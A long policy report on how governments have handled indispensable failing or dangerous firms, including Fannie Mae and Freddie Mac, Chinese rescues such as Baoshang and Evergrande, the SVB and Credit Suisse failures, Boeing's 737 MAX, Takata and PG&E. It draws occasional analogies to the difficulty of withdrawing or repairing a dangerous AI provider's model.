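The Treasury promised to fill any gap between the debts and assets of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In return it received senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for almost nothing. It put $119.8 billion into Fannie Mae and $71.7 billion into Freddie Mac. At first the companies owed the Treasury a dividend of 10% a year. When they could not afford the dividend, they drew more money from the Treasury to pay it, which increased the amount on which they owed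 dividends.

In 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the fixed dividend with one that took nearly all of the companies' profits. By July 2020 the Treasury had received just over $301 billion, about $110 billion more than it had put in. These payments did not reduce its original claim, and the companies could not save enough to pay it off. Shareholders sued FHFA over the change and won about $812 million, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

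The companies can now keep their profits, but the Treasury's claim grows by the same amount. Suppose a company has a net worth of $100 billion and the Treasury has a claim of $190 billion on it. If the company earns $25 billion and keeps it, its net worth rises to $125 billion and the claim rises to $215 billion. The claim still exceeds the company's net worth by $90 billion, which leaves nothing for the other shareholders. The combined claim on both companies reached $360.3 billion in September 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026). Fannie Mae's net worth was $116.5 billion in June 2026, after 34 profitable quarters in a row, according to its *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026).

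President Trump failed to end the conservatorships in his first term. In August 2025 his administration was planning to sell 5% to 15% of the shares for about $30 billion. By June 2026 he was saying "It's not a rush" (Bloomberg, *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). He had just given FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, a second job as acting director of national intelligence. On 20 October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected to take up the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). Four weeks later, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* (Pascus, 2026) described the effort as over for now. The Treasury's warrants expire in September 2028, 20 years after the takeover, which may force a decision.

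### Why the conservatorships have lasted

Borrowers can take out a mortgage without noticing that the government controls the two companies. The companies back roughly 70% of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026), and lenders sell them mortgages much as before. Delaying their return to private control therefore causes no visible emergency, while a badly managed exit might.

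The government also uses the companies to raise money and carry out housing policy. Since 2012 it has required them to charge lenders an extra fee, at first to help pay for a payroll tax cut. The fee raised $6.4 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has extended it to 2032. According to El Cronista's *By government orders, thousands of homeowners could cancel mortgage insurance without refinancing*, an executive order of October 2026 directed FHFA to develop a pilot program through the two companies to help borrowers cancel mortgage insurance. If a government took a stake in an AI provider, as some people have proposed, it might find it similarly hard to withdraw a model that was earning it money.

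Every exit from state control would also hurt someone. According to Delouya (2026), in *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*, Susan Wachter, a professor of real estate at the Wharton School, thinks investors would demand a higher return on mortgage securities without an explicit government guarantee. The government could sell a guarantee instead, but borrowers would probably end up paying the fee. Fannie and Freddie backed about $6.7 trillion of mortgages at the end of 2019. If interest rates on that amount rose by 0.1 percentage points, borrowers would eventually pay $6.7 billion more a year.

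Taxpayers and private shareholders have opposing interests. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Treasury could recover about $206 billion by putting the companies into receivership and selling their successors, which would leave the other shareholders with nothing, or about $170 billion by exchanging its claim for common stock. Both figures are far below the full claim, so either exit would make the government admit that it will never collect the rest. Private investors would gain if the Treasury took less than it could get, and KIOS notes that key Trump supporters could make billions.

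Simon Johnson, who argued in 2009 that finance had captured the American government, sat on one of the companies' boards until Pulte dismissed him. He called the administration's proposals "complete confusion." His theory of capture would predict an exit that favoured investors, but so far they have mostly been disappointed, and both companies' shares lost about two-thirds of their value between January and October 2026.

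Leaving things as they are also has a less visible cost, because the Treasury is still committed to providing up to $254.1 billion more if the companies' losses exceed their capital. The Treasury does not expect to pay, but says a long slump in housing could change that.

### Anbang and Baoshang

China's government controls the country's largest banks, and the Communist Party chooses their senior managers. This lets officials tell a state bank to manage a failing rival or invest in it without asking a parliament for money, and they can also arrest the rival's owner.

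Anbang, an insurer with about 2 trillion yuan of assets, had sold short-term savings products in the form of life insurance and used the money to buy companies and property abroad, including the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. The insurance regulator took control of Anbang in February 2018. The industry's protection fund, which insurers pay for, put in 60.8 billion yuan. A court sentenced the chairman, Wu Xiaohui, to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement.

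Over the next two years, the officials in charge sold more than 1 trillion yuan of Anbang's assets and paid out about 1.5 trillion yuan on its short-term products. They moved the healthier insurance business into a new company, Dajia, and began to liquidate the rest of Anbang. The state still held the insurance business through the protection fund, which owned about 98% of Dajia and found no buyer when it tried to sell its stake in 2021.

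Baoshang Bank, in Inner Mongolia, had lent about 150 billion yuan to companies connected with its main owner, the financier Xiao Jianhua, and none of it was being repaid. The central bank and the banking regulator took control in May 2019 and asked the state-owned China Construction Bank to run it. They guaranteed household savings in full, along with companies' and other banks' claims of up to 50 million yuan. Holders of larger claims shared the losses and recovered about 90% on average. The central bank later said that ordinary creditors would have recovered less than 60% without public money.

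This shocked lenders to Chinese banks, who had assumed that officials would always protect them. Small banks relied on certificates of deposit, short-term debts that they sell to other banks and funds. If a small bank has a 1% chance of failing in a year and its lenders would lose 10% if it did, they should ask for an extra 0.1% in interest. Many lenders instead stopped buying weaker banks' certificates at almost any price. They could not tell which banks resembled Baoshang, which had not published an annual report for two years, or whether the next bank's creditors would get the same help. The Reserve Primary Fund's investors had likewise rushed to withdraw their money over a loss of about 1%.

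The central bank responded by lending heavily to the market. In June it announced an extra 300 billion yuan of lending capacity for small and medium-sized banks. Officials arranged a guarantee for certificates sold by another troubled lender, Bank of Jinzhou, and in July three state-owned financial groups bought shares in it. In December a state investment fund and a provincial government company led a 100 billion yuan rescue of Hengfeng Bank. Ordinary creditors of these two banks lost nothing. Chinese officials had imposed modest losses once, but after lending between banks tightened, they went back to protecting creditors within weeks.

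They did still close Baoshang. In 2020 a new bank took over its business in Inner Mongolia and an existing bank took its branches elsewhere, with tens of billions of yuan from the deposit insurance fund. Holders of 6.5 billion yuan of junior bonds lost their entire investment. By October what was left of the old bank had about 0.4 billion yuan of assets and 206 billion yuan of debts, and a court declared it bankrupt in February 2021. The useful business had moved to other banks, much as in the sale of Marlow, but the process took almost two years instead of a weekend.

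### Huarong, 2021

Huarong was a state company, a little like Securum, that China created in 1999 to deal with state banks' bad loans. Securum closed after five years, but Huarong stayed open, expanded into property lending and other finance, and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its chairman, Lai Xiaomin, took bribes worth about 1.8 billion yuan, and the government executed him in January 2021.

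Two months later Huarong failed to publish its accounts. It owed about $22 billion on dollar bonds, mostly to foreign investors, and some of the bonds fell to around 60 cents on the dollar. Officials said very little for months. In August Huarong announced that it had lost 102.9 billion yuan in 2020 and that state-owned investors, led by the conglomerate Citic, would rescue it. They put in 42 billion yuan. The finance ministry's stake fell from more than half to little more than a quarter, and the company now carries Citic's name.

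Huarong's bondholders were repaid in full, so someone who bought at 60 cents on the dollar during the panic and held until repayment made a two-thirds profit, plus interest. This looks inconsistent with Baoshang, where large creditors took losses. The most likely reason is that the finance ministry controlled Huarong. If Huarong had defaulted, investors would have doubted the debts of many other state companies. That would support the idea that controlling a firm commits a state to supporting it, although state ownership in China does not guarantee a rescue. Yongcheng Coal, owned by a provincial government, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020.

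### Evergrande and the unfinished homes

Evergrande was a private property developer with more than $300 billion of liabilities. Like most Chinese developers, it sold flats before building them and used the buyers' money to pay for land and other projects. In 2020 officials limited how much indebted developers could borrow. Evergrande ran short of cash in 2021 and defaulted on its dollar bonds that December.

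The Chinese government sent officials to oversee Evergrande but did not take the company over or guarantee its debts. Local authorities controlled the accounts that held buyers' payments, so that the money would go to construction. In the summer of 2022, buyers at an unfinished Evergrande project in the city of Jingdezhen threatened to stop paying their mortgages, and buyers at hundreds of projects by other developers soon did the same. The government then had state banks provide special loans to finish presold homes across the country.

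Each project could succeed or fail separately from the company. Suppose a site needs 300 million yuan to complete, and the developer's 200 unsold flats there would fetch 240 million. A bank could safely lend 240 million against those flats, leaving the local government to find the other 60 million. If the developer had sold every flat and spent the money, the whole 300 million would have to come from somewhere else. This is one reason many projects restarted while others stayed empty. Evergrande said it delivered about 300,000 homes in 2022, but it had presold well over a million that it had not finished.

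Money spent on construction was not available to old creditors. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that Evergrande's foreign creditors would recover about 3.4% in a liquidation. Police detained the founder, Hui Ka Yan, in September 2023. A Hong Kong court ordered the liquidation in January 2024, and the stock exchange delisted the company in August 2025.

Officials didn't save Evergrande, but they did get some of the homes it had already sold finished. Its failure still left many suppliers unpaid and made buyers wary of every private developer. The floor area of new homes and other buildings sold in China each year fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024. Evergrande was only one cause, since the borrowing limits hit other developers too, but the slump suggests that finishing homes already sold did little to make buyers trust developers with new deposits.

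### Did stronger powers mean fewer rescues?

| Firm | State control | Owners | Creditors | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordbanken | 1992–2013, with the bad loans gone by 1997 | Bought out | Paid in full | The healthy bank |
| RBS | 2008–2025 | Kept about a sixth | Ordinary creditors paid in full | A much smaller bank |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Since 2008 | Kept shares that pay nothing | Paid in full | Both companies |
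| Uniper | Since 2022 | Sold at a huge loss | Paid in full | Gas supply and the company |
| Anbang | 2018–2020, but the state kept its successor | Chairman jailed, old company liquidated | Policyholders paid | Insurance, in a new company |
| Baoshang | 2019–2021 | Lost everything | About 90% for large creditors, nothing for junior bondholders | Banking, at two other banks |
| Huarong | State-owned throughout | Stakes diluted | Paid in full | The company, with a new name |
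| Evergrande | No formal takeover | Lost nearly everything | A few cents expected for foreign creditors | Construction of some presold homes |

Chinese officials were not especially quick to take over failing firms. They detained Anbang's chairman eight months before taking over the company, and had held Xiao for more than two years before taking over Baoshang. The FDIC closed and sold Washington Mutual, which was several times Baoshang's size, in one evening. It had a legal procedure, an insurance fund and a willing buyer, and these seem to matter more for speed than the power to give orders.

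China punished the people in charge far more severely. Xiao received 13 years in prison in 2022, while Fred Goodwin, the former head of RBS, lost his knighthood and part of his pension. Prison sentences might discourage other owners from looting their banks. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, which also uses corruption cases against people it distrusts, so an owner could reasonably conclude that political protection is safer than prudent lending.

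The table understates the losses that Western governments imposed on creditors, because it includes only Western firms that the state took over. American officials imposed much heavier losses on Lehman's creditors and Washington Mutual's bondholders than Chinese officials did on Baoshang's ordinary creditors. Soon after seeing how markets reacted, officials in both countries gave creditors more protection.

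Eight cases are too few to show how often each system rescues firms, but they suggest that China's stronger powers changed how it carried out rescues without making them less common. Chinese officials could remove owners at will and divide losses among creditors by announcement, which the New York Fed could not do when it asked AIG's counterparties for a discount. They could also make state banks and state investors pay, so that much of the cost never appeared in the government's budget. But like officials elsewhere, they feared contagion, and they kept the firms' business going in every case except part of Evergrande's. In both systems, closing a firm was easiest where officials had first moved its useful business elsewhere. Where they kept the company whole, as with Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Huarong, they ended up protecting its creditors as well.

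## Bank failure rules after 2008 and their test in 2023

In 2008 officials improvised rescues and closures, often over a weekend. Governments then tackled time inconsistency much as Stern and Feldman had recommended, by planning in advance how an indispensable bank could fail with little enough damage that officials would allow it. The first hard test of the new rules came in March 2023.

### How the new rules work

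Under the Dodd-Frank Act, large American banks must write living wills that show how they could go through bankruptcy without causing widespread damage. A plan explains what each of the bank's companies does, which services they share and which businesses another firm could buy. According to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC send a plan back if they jointly decide it is not credible. A bank that still fails to fix its plan may have to hold more capital or, eventually, sell some of its businesses.

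Title II of the Act is a backup for cases where ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to use it after receiving recommendations from regulators and consulting the president. The FDIC then takes over the bank's parent company as receiver. It dismisses the managers responsible for the failure and moves the subsidiaries into a temporary bridge company, while shareholders and bondholders keep only claims on the old parent. The branches can open as usual. Counterparties must wait a business day before cancelling their contracts, which gives the FDIC time to transfer them. No official could do this for AIG. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the business running, and if the firm's assets don't cover the loan, other large financial firms must pay the rest.

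This depends on the parent having enough bonds to absorb the losses, so the largest banks must issue bonds whose holders understand that they will lose money if the bank fails. In a bail-in, an authority turns these bonds into shares. The table shows a simple example in billions of dollars.

| | Before the losses | After losing $10 billion | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
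| Deposits and other protected debts | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Capital | 8 | –2 | 10 |

The old shareholders lose their entire $8 billion. The bondholders give up claims of $12 billion and become the owners of a bank with $10 billion of capital, so they lose about 17%. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank has more capital than it started with.

But the bail-in doesn't raise any cash, so if depositors keep withdrawing their money, the bank still has to borrow, probably from the central bank. The rules can therefore spare taxpayers the losses and still require a very large public loan.

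### Banco Popular, 2017

European authorities handled the failure of Spain's Banco Popular almost exactly as the lawmakers who wrote Europe's rules had intended. In early June 2017, the bank's cash position worsened so quickly that the ECB, the euro area's central bank, concluded that it would soon be unable to pay its debts, and on 6 June declared it "failing or likely to fail". The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles the failure of the euro area's largest banks, had already been looking for a buyer. On 7 June it sold the whole bank to Santander, a larger Spanish rival, for one euro.

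Before the sale, the SRB cancelled Banco Popular's shares and its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, risky debt that normally takes losses right after shareholders do. It converted the next layer of bonds into shares and gave them to Santander, so those bondholders also lost everything. Spain's resolution authority, FROB (2017), estimated the losses at up to €8.2 billion. Depositors kept full access to their money, and the SRB (2017) said it had used no public funds. Santander planned to raise €7 billion from investors to cover the missing capital, according to Central Banking's *ECB approves resolution of Spanish bank*.

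Banco Popular's sale was a fairly easy case, because markets were calm and there was a strong buyer that already knew the Spanish market. The bank's ordinary bondholders lost nothing, so the sale did not show whether officials would impose losses on them. Less than three weeks later, the Italian government spent nearly €5 billion winding down two smaller banks outside the European procedure.

### Silicon Valley Bank

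Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served American technology start-ups and their investors. It had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, but regulators had not classed it as systemically important. It did not have to issue loss-absorbing bonds, and it filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC only in December 2022. The FDIC was still reviewing the plan when the bank failed, according to the Financial Stability Board's review of the crisis, *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

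On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the morning after. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008. California's regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March, before the FDIC had time to look for a buyer.

The FDIC first followed its normal rules at Silicon Valley Bank. It protected insured deposits and told other depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. Over the weekend, depositors at similar banks began moving their money, and New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion of assets. The FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, but there is an emergency exception for cases where doing so would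 have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial activity". On Sunday officials used that exception to protect every depositor at both banks.

The FDIC estimated in May 2023 that protecting the uninsured deposits would cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for SVB. Other banks had to pay this through a special charge. SVB's shareholders lost their investment, its bondholders could expect to recover little or nothing, and the FDIC removed the board and most senior executives. The $14.2 billion was about 7% of SVB's assets, so a modest amount of loss-absorbing bonds could have covered most of it. Depositors might also have been slower to withdraw their money if they had known that bondholders would take losses before them.

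The Federal Reserve also helped banks that had not failed. It lent against safe bonds at their face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would have sold for $85. Even so, First Republic, which had about $230 billion in assets, failed on 1 May. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan without using the exception, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $13 billion. JPMorgan took on all its depositors, so large depositors avoided losses there too.

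### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had about CHF 530 billion in assets and was on the list of global systemically important banks, so officials had prepared for its failure. In October 2022, clients withdrew up to CHF 15 billion a day. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, then spent months preparing a bail-in with American and British officials. Clients rushed to withdraw money again in March 2023, days after SVB failed. By the weekend of 18 March, officials could choose between the prepared bail-in and a merger with UBS, the other large Swiss bank. They had rejected nationalization early on, partly because of the burden on taxpayers.

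| | The bail-in they had prepared | The merger they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Nothing | UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| AT1 bondholders | Nothing | Nothing |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Shares in Credit Suisse | No losses |
| New central bank loans | Up to CHF 100 billion, with a government guarantee | Up to CHF 200 billion, half with a government guarantee |
| Government cover for losses on assets | None | Up to CHF 9 billion |
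| The bank | Independent, with new managers | Part of UBS |

The Swiss government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets after UBS bore the first CHF 5 billion. It also issued an emergency decree so that neither bank's shareholders could vote on the merger.

Officials said the merger would give clients and markets immediate certainty, while a bail-in when markets were so nervous might set off trouble in Switzerland and abroad. But a Swiss expert group found that most of the foreign authorities and private institutions it interviewed saw a considerably smaller risk of a financial crisis than the officials did. Thirteen large investors told the FSB that markets had expected bondholders to take losses. The FSB interviewed them in July, though, after the panic had passed, when it was easier to be calm about a bail-in.

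Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion in emergency loans by the end of March 2023 and repaid them all, according to finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without using it.

### Speed, foreign law and the fear of going first

Lack of time explains more about how the authorities handled SVB than about how they handled Credit Suisse. FINMA had reduced the time it needed to carry out a bail-in to five days and had the documents ready that weekend. The FDIC had less than two days between the start of the run on SVB and the bank's closure. Bank apps and instant payments let depositors move their money at any hour, and SVB's customers were urging each other on social media to do so.

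Foreign law was a bigger obstacle for Credit Suisse, because Americans held many of its bail-in bonds. US law treats converting bonds into shares as a sale of shares, so the bank must file a prospectus or qualify for an exemption. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. The SEC's staff also thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures in one weekend. UBS had to file a prospectus for the merger too, but it had almost three months to complete the deal. But the foreign authorities involved had told FINMA they were ready to support a bail-in, so the legal problems were probably not decisive.

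The remaining explanation is the fear of going first. Nobody had used a bail-in on a global bank, and this one would have converted more than CHF 50 billion of debt during a panic. If Swiss officials thought a bail-in was four percentage points more likely than a merger to start a crisis costing CHF 500 billion, the extra risk would have had an expected cost of CHF 20 billion, more than twice the guarantee they gave UBS. Every country would have learned from a successful bail-in that the method works, but Switzerland would have borne most of the risk.

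American officials have the same problem with Title II. Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, said that until it successfully closed a global bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Such doubts about an untested plan, whether for a bank or an AI service, can be fully resolved only by using it, and officials have good reason to avoid trying it for the first time in a crisis.

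### Did the rules fail?

The American Banker opinion article *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* argues that SVB and Credit Suisse proved regulators had not solved the problem of banks that are too big to fail. It adds that regulators found shortcomings in the latest living wills of four of the five largest American banks.

The FSB concluded that its framework was sound, because the Swiss authorities had a workable alternative to the course they chose. It also pointed out that shareholders of the American banks lost their investments, and that Credit Suisse's shareholders and AT1 bondholders lost heavily. The FSB wrote the rules it was judging, and its members include the authorities that made these decisions.

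The FSB is probably right that the bail-in could have gone ahead, since FINMA said it would have ordered one that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. Having that option may also have helped officials get a better deal. Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 60% less than their shares had been worth on Friday, and they would have received nothing in a bail-in.

But critics are right about the bail-in debt. Regulators had spent years making sure Credit Suisse had enough of it, yet the holders of that debt lost nothing when the bank failed. The rules gave officials a better option than they had with Lehman, but officials were still unwilling to use it.

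### What courts and legislators have decided since

AT1 bondholders lost CHF 16.5 billion in the merger, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, kept part of their investment. About 3,000 bondholders challenged FINMA's order to write off the bonds. FINMA argued that the order was a political act that no court could review, according to DLA Piper (2025), but Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court disagreed and revoked the order on 1 October 2025.

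The bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a "viability event". The court found that none had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support had only supplied cash. It also found that the emergency decree behind the order was unconstitutional in several respects, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). It has not decided whether the bondholders should get their bonds back. FINMA and UBS appealed, and the bonds remain worthless, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The appeal was still pending in October 2026. If the bondholders win, a rescue that seemed to cost the public nothing could become expensive for UBS or the Swiss government.

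Other rulings have favoured the government. Feller and Frey (2026) report in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* that the Federal Supreme Court upheld the government's use of emergency powers in a separate case. The court also let the government cancel or cut senior bankers' bonuses, Bloomberg reported in *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. These powers make it harder for Switzerland to commit to its planned procedure, because a future government could again set it aside by decree.

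In August 2023, American regulators proposed requiring banks with at least $100 billion in assets to issue loss-absorbing debt. The European Union, Britain and Hong Kong already had such requirements for banks outside the global list, according to the FSB's *The importance of resolution planning and loss absorbing capacity* (2024).

In August 2026 the Swiss government proposed that large banks prepare a minimum amount of collateral for emergency loans, because Credit Suisse had too little ready. Parliament is also considering a rule that would make UBS hold shareholders' capital equal to 90% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries, so that it could sell one at a large loss without ruining the parent bank. The upper house backed the rule in September, and a lower house committee narrowly followed in November, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for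 UBS*. UBS would need about $16 billion more capital and says the rule would make it less competitive.

FINMA now says UBS's bondholders could absorb its losses, but the bank would still need government-backed emergency cash, according to Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators' Power to Intervene* (2026). If UBS fails, officials probably can't arrange a takeover, as they did in 2023, because Switzerland no longer has another bank large enough to buy it.

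## Dangerous products and offences at firms that were kept alive

Officials had to intervene at Credit Suisse because its clients were leaving. A dangerous AI provider might keep its customers, so it is more like firms that hurt people through their products or crimes than firms that ran out of money. Officials can stop such a firm's product, punish the firm, or do both, and they have usually found it much easier to stop the product than to punish the firm.

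### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software pushed it down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts.

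Regulators let the plane keep flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified it, told pilots how to respond to the fault and waited for Boeing to fix the software. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. At that rate, the chance of another crash during a six-month wait would be nearly one in five, though it was lower at first because airlines had only a few hundred of the planes. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people.

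China grounded the plane the next day, and Indonesia soon followed. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March, while the FAA said it still had "no basis" for a grounding. Canada grounded the plane on 13 March, and the United States did the same a few hours later, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The FAA, which knew the plane best, was therefore the last major regulator to act. It may have been protecting an American manufacturer, or just have wanted proof of a common cause, which most of the others did not wait for. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

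The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once for each warning and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install the software, separate some wiring, test-fly every stored plane and train their pilots in a simulator. European regulators approved the plane in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

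Airlines could manage without the 737 MAX because it accounted for fewer than 400 of the roughly 25,000 airliners worldwide. They flew older planes, leased others and cancelled some flights. From March 2020 the pandemic left them with more planes than they needed, so the second half of the grounding cost them much less than the first.

Replacing Boeing itself would have been far harder. Only Airbus made comparable airliners in large numbers, and it had years of orders to fill. Boeing also builds military aircraft. When the pandemic hit, Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies important to national security, with Boeing in mind. Boeing borrowed $25 billion from private investors instead.

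### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two of its employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. They agreed to drop the charge if Boeing complied with the terms of their agreement for three years. Boeing also agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. According to FlightGlobal, $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

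Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, which put its government contracts in question. It talked to the Defense Department about how to keep them, according to Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon* (2024). Law professors and analysts interviewed for The Seattle Times' *Why US government may still do business with Boeing* thought the government was unlikely to ban Boeing because it depended too much on the company.

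That was never tested, because Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly over how it would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors offered a deal with no guilty plea and no independent monitor. Boeing would pay another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million to victims' families and $455 million for its own compliance work. Prosecutors said a jury might acquit the company. O'Connor was unconvinced, because they already had a confession, and he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He still dismissed the case in November 2025, because he had no power to make prosecutors continue.

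Some of the families appealed. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that the law did not let the court review the dismissal itself. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

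After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA used a milder measure, limiting Boeing to 38 new 737s a month and raising the limit to 42 in October 2025, as Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes* reports. The limit gave Boeing a financial reason to improve its factories, and airlines still got most of their planes.

### Takata's replacement airbags

Takata, a Japanese company, made tens of millions of airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can break down after years of heat and humidity. A damaged inflator could explode when the airbag opened and throw pieces of metal at the people in the car. By April 2018 the defect had been linked to at least 22 deaths and more than 180 injuries, and carmakers had recalled about 50 million inflators in the United States alone, according to Claims Journal (2018).

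Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in early 2017 for hiding test results from carmakers, and agreed to pay them $850 million. That June it filed for bankruptcy in Japan and the United States. Fortune (2017) reported that a research firm put its liabilities at 1.7 trillion yen, or $15 billion.

Closing Takata immediately would have removed one of the main sources of replacement inflators. Suppose 24 million cars each need a new inflator and suppliers make a million a month in total, 400,000 of them at the bankrupt company. The repairs would take 24 months if the company stayed open, but 40 months if it closed and the other suppliers could not expand, leaving many more people driving with the old part in the meantime.

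The carmakers and Takata agreed to split the company. Key Safety Systems, an American supplier with a Chinese owner, paid about $1.6 billion for the seat belts, steering wheels and other sound businesses. It did not buy the ammonium nitrate lines, which went into a trust to make replacement parts, according to Davis Polk's *Advice to Volkswagen on the global restructuring of Takata*. The carmakers promised up to $400 million to keep Takata going, according to Carrier Management (2017). Takata planned to make inflators until 2020 and then close that business, according to *Takata Files for Bankruptcy, Recall Repairs to Continue*. Takata's chairman, Shigehisa Takada, left when the sale was complete.

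GM's useful business had also moved to a new owner, without most of the old debts. But the old GM had little left to do except sell property and pay creditors, while the old Takata had to keep its factories running. Some of the replacement airbag inflators used the same propellant, ammonium nitrate. They were much safer than the ones they replaced because the chemical takes years to break down, but some cars would need a second repair later.

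In June 2016 American regulators told owners of certain Hondas from 2001 to 2003 not to drive them until they were repaired, because their airbag inflators had up to a 50% chance of exploding in a crash. In most other cars, an airbag that would probably work was still safer than none.

The people who had caused the danger were therefore needed to remove it. An AI provider could be in the same position if only its engineers could repair a model that customers had built into their systems.

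### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in California. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. In 2016, a jury convicted PG&E of five pipeline safety crimes and of obstructing the investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the maximum, and put it on probation for five years.

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on an old PG&E power line and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid less than $4 million in fines. It faced far larger compensation claims, worth billions of dollars, from the fires of 2017 and 2018, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of them.

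PG&E's customers could not leave because the company owned the only wires to their homes. San Francisco offered to buy the wires in the city for $2.5 billion, and PG&E refused. The company could raise money against decades of future bills, so the victims of the fires it had caused stood to get more if it stayed in business than if it closed. The main settlement promised them $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended partly on how well the company did.

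The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had to approve the bankruptcy plan, and it used this power to impose conditions. According to its press release of May 2020, CPUC (2020), PG&E had to change its board and set up local operating regions. It also had to accept a new oversight process with six steps, which become harsher if its safety record does not improve:

1. PG&E reports more often and submits a plan to correct the problem.
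2. The regulator supervises its management and operations more closely.
3. An independent monitor examines the company.
4. A chief restructuring officer takes charge of safety improvements.
5. The regulator asks a court to appoint a receiver.
6. The regulator reviews PG&E's licence and can revoke it.

A separate state law of June 2020 provided for a nonprofit company, Golden State Energy, that could take over PG&E's wires and customers if the company lost its licence. Many threats against indispensable firms are hard to believe because no one else is ready to provide the service, but California now had some plan for who would supply the electricity.

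The regulator has used only the first step. It began that step in April 2021 because PG&E had not prioritized the most dangerous areas in its fire prevention work, Courthouse News reported. Three months later a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres. In January 2022 William Alsup, the judge who supervised PG&E's probation, wrote that the company remained "a continuing menace to California". The regulator released PG&E from the process late that year without moving to the second step.

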